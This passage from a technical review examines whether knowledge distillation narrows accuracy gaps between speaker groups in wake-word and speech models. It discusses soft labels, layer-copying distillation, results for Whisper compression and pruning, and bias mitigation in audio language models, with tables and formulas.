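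Using the largest difference throughout changes other results too. The teacher's accent reduction falls from 41% to about 21%, because neither of its two misses involves southern or non-native speakers, so both groups have perfect scores. The student's age reduction falls from 15.10% to about 0.3%, assuming its count for speakers aged 31 to 40 is still four, as in the baseline.

The accent gap can be a misleading measure. All six results for the small detector are consistent with three misses for northern speakers, the same as the baseline, and differ only in the number of misses for central-southern speakers. The two methods that reduced the gap by 40.48% raised that number from seven to nine, and the two that increased the gap by 40.19% lowered it to five. Filter augmentation, which increased the gap, missed 12 phrases in total, the fewest of any version of the small detector. A developer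 choosing by accent gap would reject it in favour of a method that missed 16, although northern speakers did equally well with both.

López and colleagues acknowledge many of the study's weaknesses. They describe the fairness figures as "indicative trends" because some groups have so few speakers, and note that they examined one attribute at a time. They also note that F1 doesn't separate false accepts from misses, that the results apply to a single decision threshold of 0.5, and that the additional training audio came from other sources. False accepts are a particular concern because the test has only about 75 recordings without the wake phrase, while a detector in a kitchen picks up other speech for hours a day.

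### How soft labels could help

Distillation might narrow group gaps even if the teacher is no fairer than the student. López and colleagues cite *Fairness without Demographics through Knowledge Distillation* (Chai, Jang and Wang, 2022) for the idea of training a compact, robust student, but that paper gives a different reason to expect a benefit. Chai and colleagues deliberately overfitted a large teacher to its training data, then trained a smaller student on a mixture of the true labels and the teacher's probabilities, without using group labels.

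The table shows how much error rates differed between groups among people with the same true label. The differences are in percentage points and cover criminal records, census data and photographs of faces.

| Prediction | Groups compared by | Teacher | Student, true labels | Student, with teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Race | 39.64 | 38.34 | 21.32 |
| Reoffending | Sex | 34.41 | 20.25 | 14.32 |
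| High income | Race | 17.76 | 14.43 | 10.34 |
| High income | Sex | 24.47 | 18.82 | 12.23 |
| Attractiveness | Sex | 31.47 | 26.42 | 11.43 |
| Sex | Age | 17.46 | 17.32 | 10.13 |

In every row the teacher has a larger gap than the ordinary student, yet distilling from the teacher narrows the student's gap. The student can't have inherited this smaller gap from the teacher. Chai and colleagues attribute the improvement to the soft labels, which are targets between 0 and 1.

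An experiment without a teacher supports them. The census data include each person's actual income, so Chai and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no label for earning over $50,000 with a number that depended on how far the income was from that threshold. The gap between the sexes fell from 16.65 to 12.37 points, and accuracy stayed at about 85%. Random soft labels lowered the gap only to 15.57. Information about which incomes were close to the threshold seems to have helped.

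Their theory is that soft labels change how much each example counts. If $y$ is the true label, $\hat{y}$ the teacher's probability, α the weight on the teacher and $z_1 - z_0$ the student's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", the soft label changes the loss by

$$\Delta = \alpha\,(y-\hat{y})\,(z_1 - z_0)$$

When the true label is "yes" and the student predicts it correctly, $z_1 - z_0$ is positive, so the loss rises, and it rises most when the teacher was unsure. The loss falls if the student gets the example wrong. Chai and colleagues conclude that training gives more weight to hard examples that the student classifies correctly, and that disadvantaged groups are more likely to benefit.

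However, a higher loss on an example doesn't always make training focus on it in a useful way. Suppose the correct answer is "yes", the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 80% and the student gives it 90%. Training on the true label would push the student towards 100%, while training only on the teacher's probability would push it back towards 80%. Soft labels therefore also keep the student from becoming overconfident about borderline cases, which may be the more important effect.

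The wake-word student has the same kind of target, so it could benefit in the same way. But a very accurate teacher's outputs may add little information beyond the true labels. If the teacher assigns a probability of 99.99% to the correct label for a training clip, a temperature of 2 only lowers this to 99%, which is still close to the true label's 100%. *What is Left After Distillation?* (2024) reports that higher temperatures made students fairer on image and text data, sometimes fairer than their teachers. López and colleagues used only one temperature.

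Students can also inherit a teacher's faults. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022), the teacher classified faces by sex more accurately than the student on average, but did relatively badly on faces of one race. Distillation raised the student's overall accuracy, but raised it less for that race. For OK Aura, it would be useful to test a second copy of the small detector as the teacher. If it narrowed the gaps as much as w2v-BERT 2.0 did, the benefit would come from soft labels or extra training, and the large encoder would be unnecessary.

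### Copying layers instead of answers

If the aim is to pass on a representation, the student can copy the teacher's hidden layers directly. Chang, Yang and Lee (2021), in *DistilHuBERT*, trained a student with two Transformer layers to reproduce layers 4, 8 and 12 of HuBERT Base. Each of these layers has its own small prediction network on top of the student, which the researchers remove after training. The loss for layer $l$ is

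$$\mathcal{L}^{(l)} = \sum_{t}\left[\frac{1}{D}\,\lVert h_t^{(l)}-\hat{h}_t^{(l)}\rVert_1 - \lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\cos(h_t^{(l)},\hat{h}_t^{(l)})\right)\right]$$

where $\hat{h}_t^{(l)}$ is the teacher's vector for frame $t$, $h_t^{(l)}$ is the student's prediction of it, and $D$ is the number of values in each vector. The first part penalises differences in the values, and the second penalises differences in direction. For a 1.5-second clip, one layer provides about 75 × 768 = 57,600 numbers to copy. The wake-word teacher provides one.

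The choice of layer also affects how much information about the voice the student ends up with. Chang and colleagues compared students that copied different layers:

| Layers copied | Speaker identification | WER |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76.85% | 14.90% |
| 8 | 61.52% | 12.28% |
| 12 | 65.14% | 13.48% |
| 4, 8 and 12 | 73.54% | 13.34% |

The student that copied layer 8 was the worst at identifying speakers and the best at transcription. (All of them started with the teacher's convolutional blocks and first two layers, so some information about the voice could have come from there.)

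These students would make a good test of the wake-word hypothesis because they share a design and a teacher but keep different amounts of information about the speaker. If losing that information makes a model fairer, the student that copied layer 8 should have smaller group gaps on the Sonos recordings than the one that copied layer 4, after allowing for its lower error rate. Chang and colleagues report only averages, not results by group.

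Wang, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Effective Distillation of Self-Supervised Speech Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, also compared the two kinds of distillation on average performance. They trained small versions of HuBERT either to copy its hidden layers or to match its output probabilities, then fine-tuned them for transcription. With one hour of labelled speech, a 12-layer student that copied layers had a WER of 37.77%, and one that matched outputs had 32.71%. With 100 hours, copying layers did better, at 7.50% against 8.40%. So matching outputs can work well, but HuBERT outputs a probability for every cluster label in every frame, which conveys much more about the speech sounds than a single probability for the whole clip.

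Distilling a speech model by copying its layers seems to lose more information about the speaker than about the words. In *Multi-Distillation from Speech and Music Representation Models* (Wei, Lin and colleagues, 2025), distillation lowered WavLM Base+'s score from 97.37% to 95.59% on keyword spotting and from 89.00% to 63.30% on speaker identification. HuBERT lost about 1 percentage point on keyword spotting and 10 on speaker identification. The paper gives no results by speaker group, so it isn't known whether the added keyword errors were spread evenly across groups.

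### Distilled models tested by group

A larger group-level test comes from ordinary transcription, though it used Whisper rather than a self-supervised encoder. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compared three Distil-Whisper students with the teachers whose transcripts they learned from. It made 27 comparisons across Fair-Speech, Common Voice and AfriSpeech-200 at several levels of numerical precision.

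The gap between groups narrowed in 21 comparisons, widened in four and hardly changed in two. The four that widened all involved the medium-sized pair and ethnicity on Fair-Speech. This is more encouraging than the OK Aura result, and it comes from far more recordings.

However, overall WER rose in all 27 comparisons, by 0.07% to 31.4% of the teacher's WER. Ginjala and colleagues measured the gap as the worst group's WER divided by the best group's. This ratio can fall even when every group's WER rises and the difference in percentage points grows. They describe the narrowing in terms of relative parity and do not establish its cause. The 27 comparisons also overlap heavily because they involve only three student models.

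Distillation still did better than pruning, another way of shrinking the same models. Pruning half of the weights from the largest Whisper more than doubled the difference in WER between Black and Asian speakers on Fair-Speech. *Tiny, always-on and fragile* (2022) studies how design choices in keyword detectors small enough for a phone affect women and men. According to Lin, Tsai and colleagues, it found that the gap between the sexes increased sharply once pruning removed more than half of a detector's weights. Part of the unevenness in a small detector may therefore come from its size, regardless of its teacher.

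The experiment closest to the wake-word hypothesis is in *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods* (Al Ali, Libovický and Lauscher, 2026). It used gradient reversal to make the audio encoders of three language models that accept speech less sensitive to the speaker's sex. Each altered model then served as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original on prompts that invited a stereotype, such as asking what the speaker is doing in a kindergarten. For general tasks, the student learned from the unaltered model.

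To measure bias, they played a recording and asked which of two words, such as "collaborative" or "independent", better described the speaker. The score is zero if the choice doesn't depend on the speaker's sex. A score of 0.40 means the odds of choosing the stereotypically masculine word are about 1.5 times as high for men as for women.

| Model | Original | Altered teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
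| Qwen2-Audio | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

Two of the students achieved somewhat more than half of their teacher's reduction in bias, and the Qwen3-Omni student achieved about a seventh. Training a student to match its teacher's outputs can therefore pass on some of that reduction. Conditions were favorable here, because the students were as large as their teachers and learned from the probabilities of whole written answers.

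The students' treatment of men and women became more even without their losing track of the speaker's sex. When asked, the Qwen3-Omni student identified it correctly 99.9% of the time and the Nemotron student 93.4%, which is what Al Ali and colleagues intended. The teachers hadn't lost the information entirely either. The Nemotron teacher declined to answer for 37% of the recordings, but was right 81% of the time when it did answer. (The bias score concerns the choice of words, so it doesn't show whether either sex would get more recognition errors.)

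Some evidence from keyword detection supports giving a small model more information about the speaker. Labrador, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Personalizing Keyword Spotting with Speaker Information*, fed the output of a speaker-recognition system into a keyword detector. Accuracy improved substantially, particularly for under-represented groups of speakers, and the detector needed only about 1% more parameters. López and colleagues consider this kind of personalisation impractical for small always-on detectors because it typically requires users to enrol their voices. But Labrador and colleagues also tried extracting the speaker information from the incoming audio, which would work for speakers the device has never heard.
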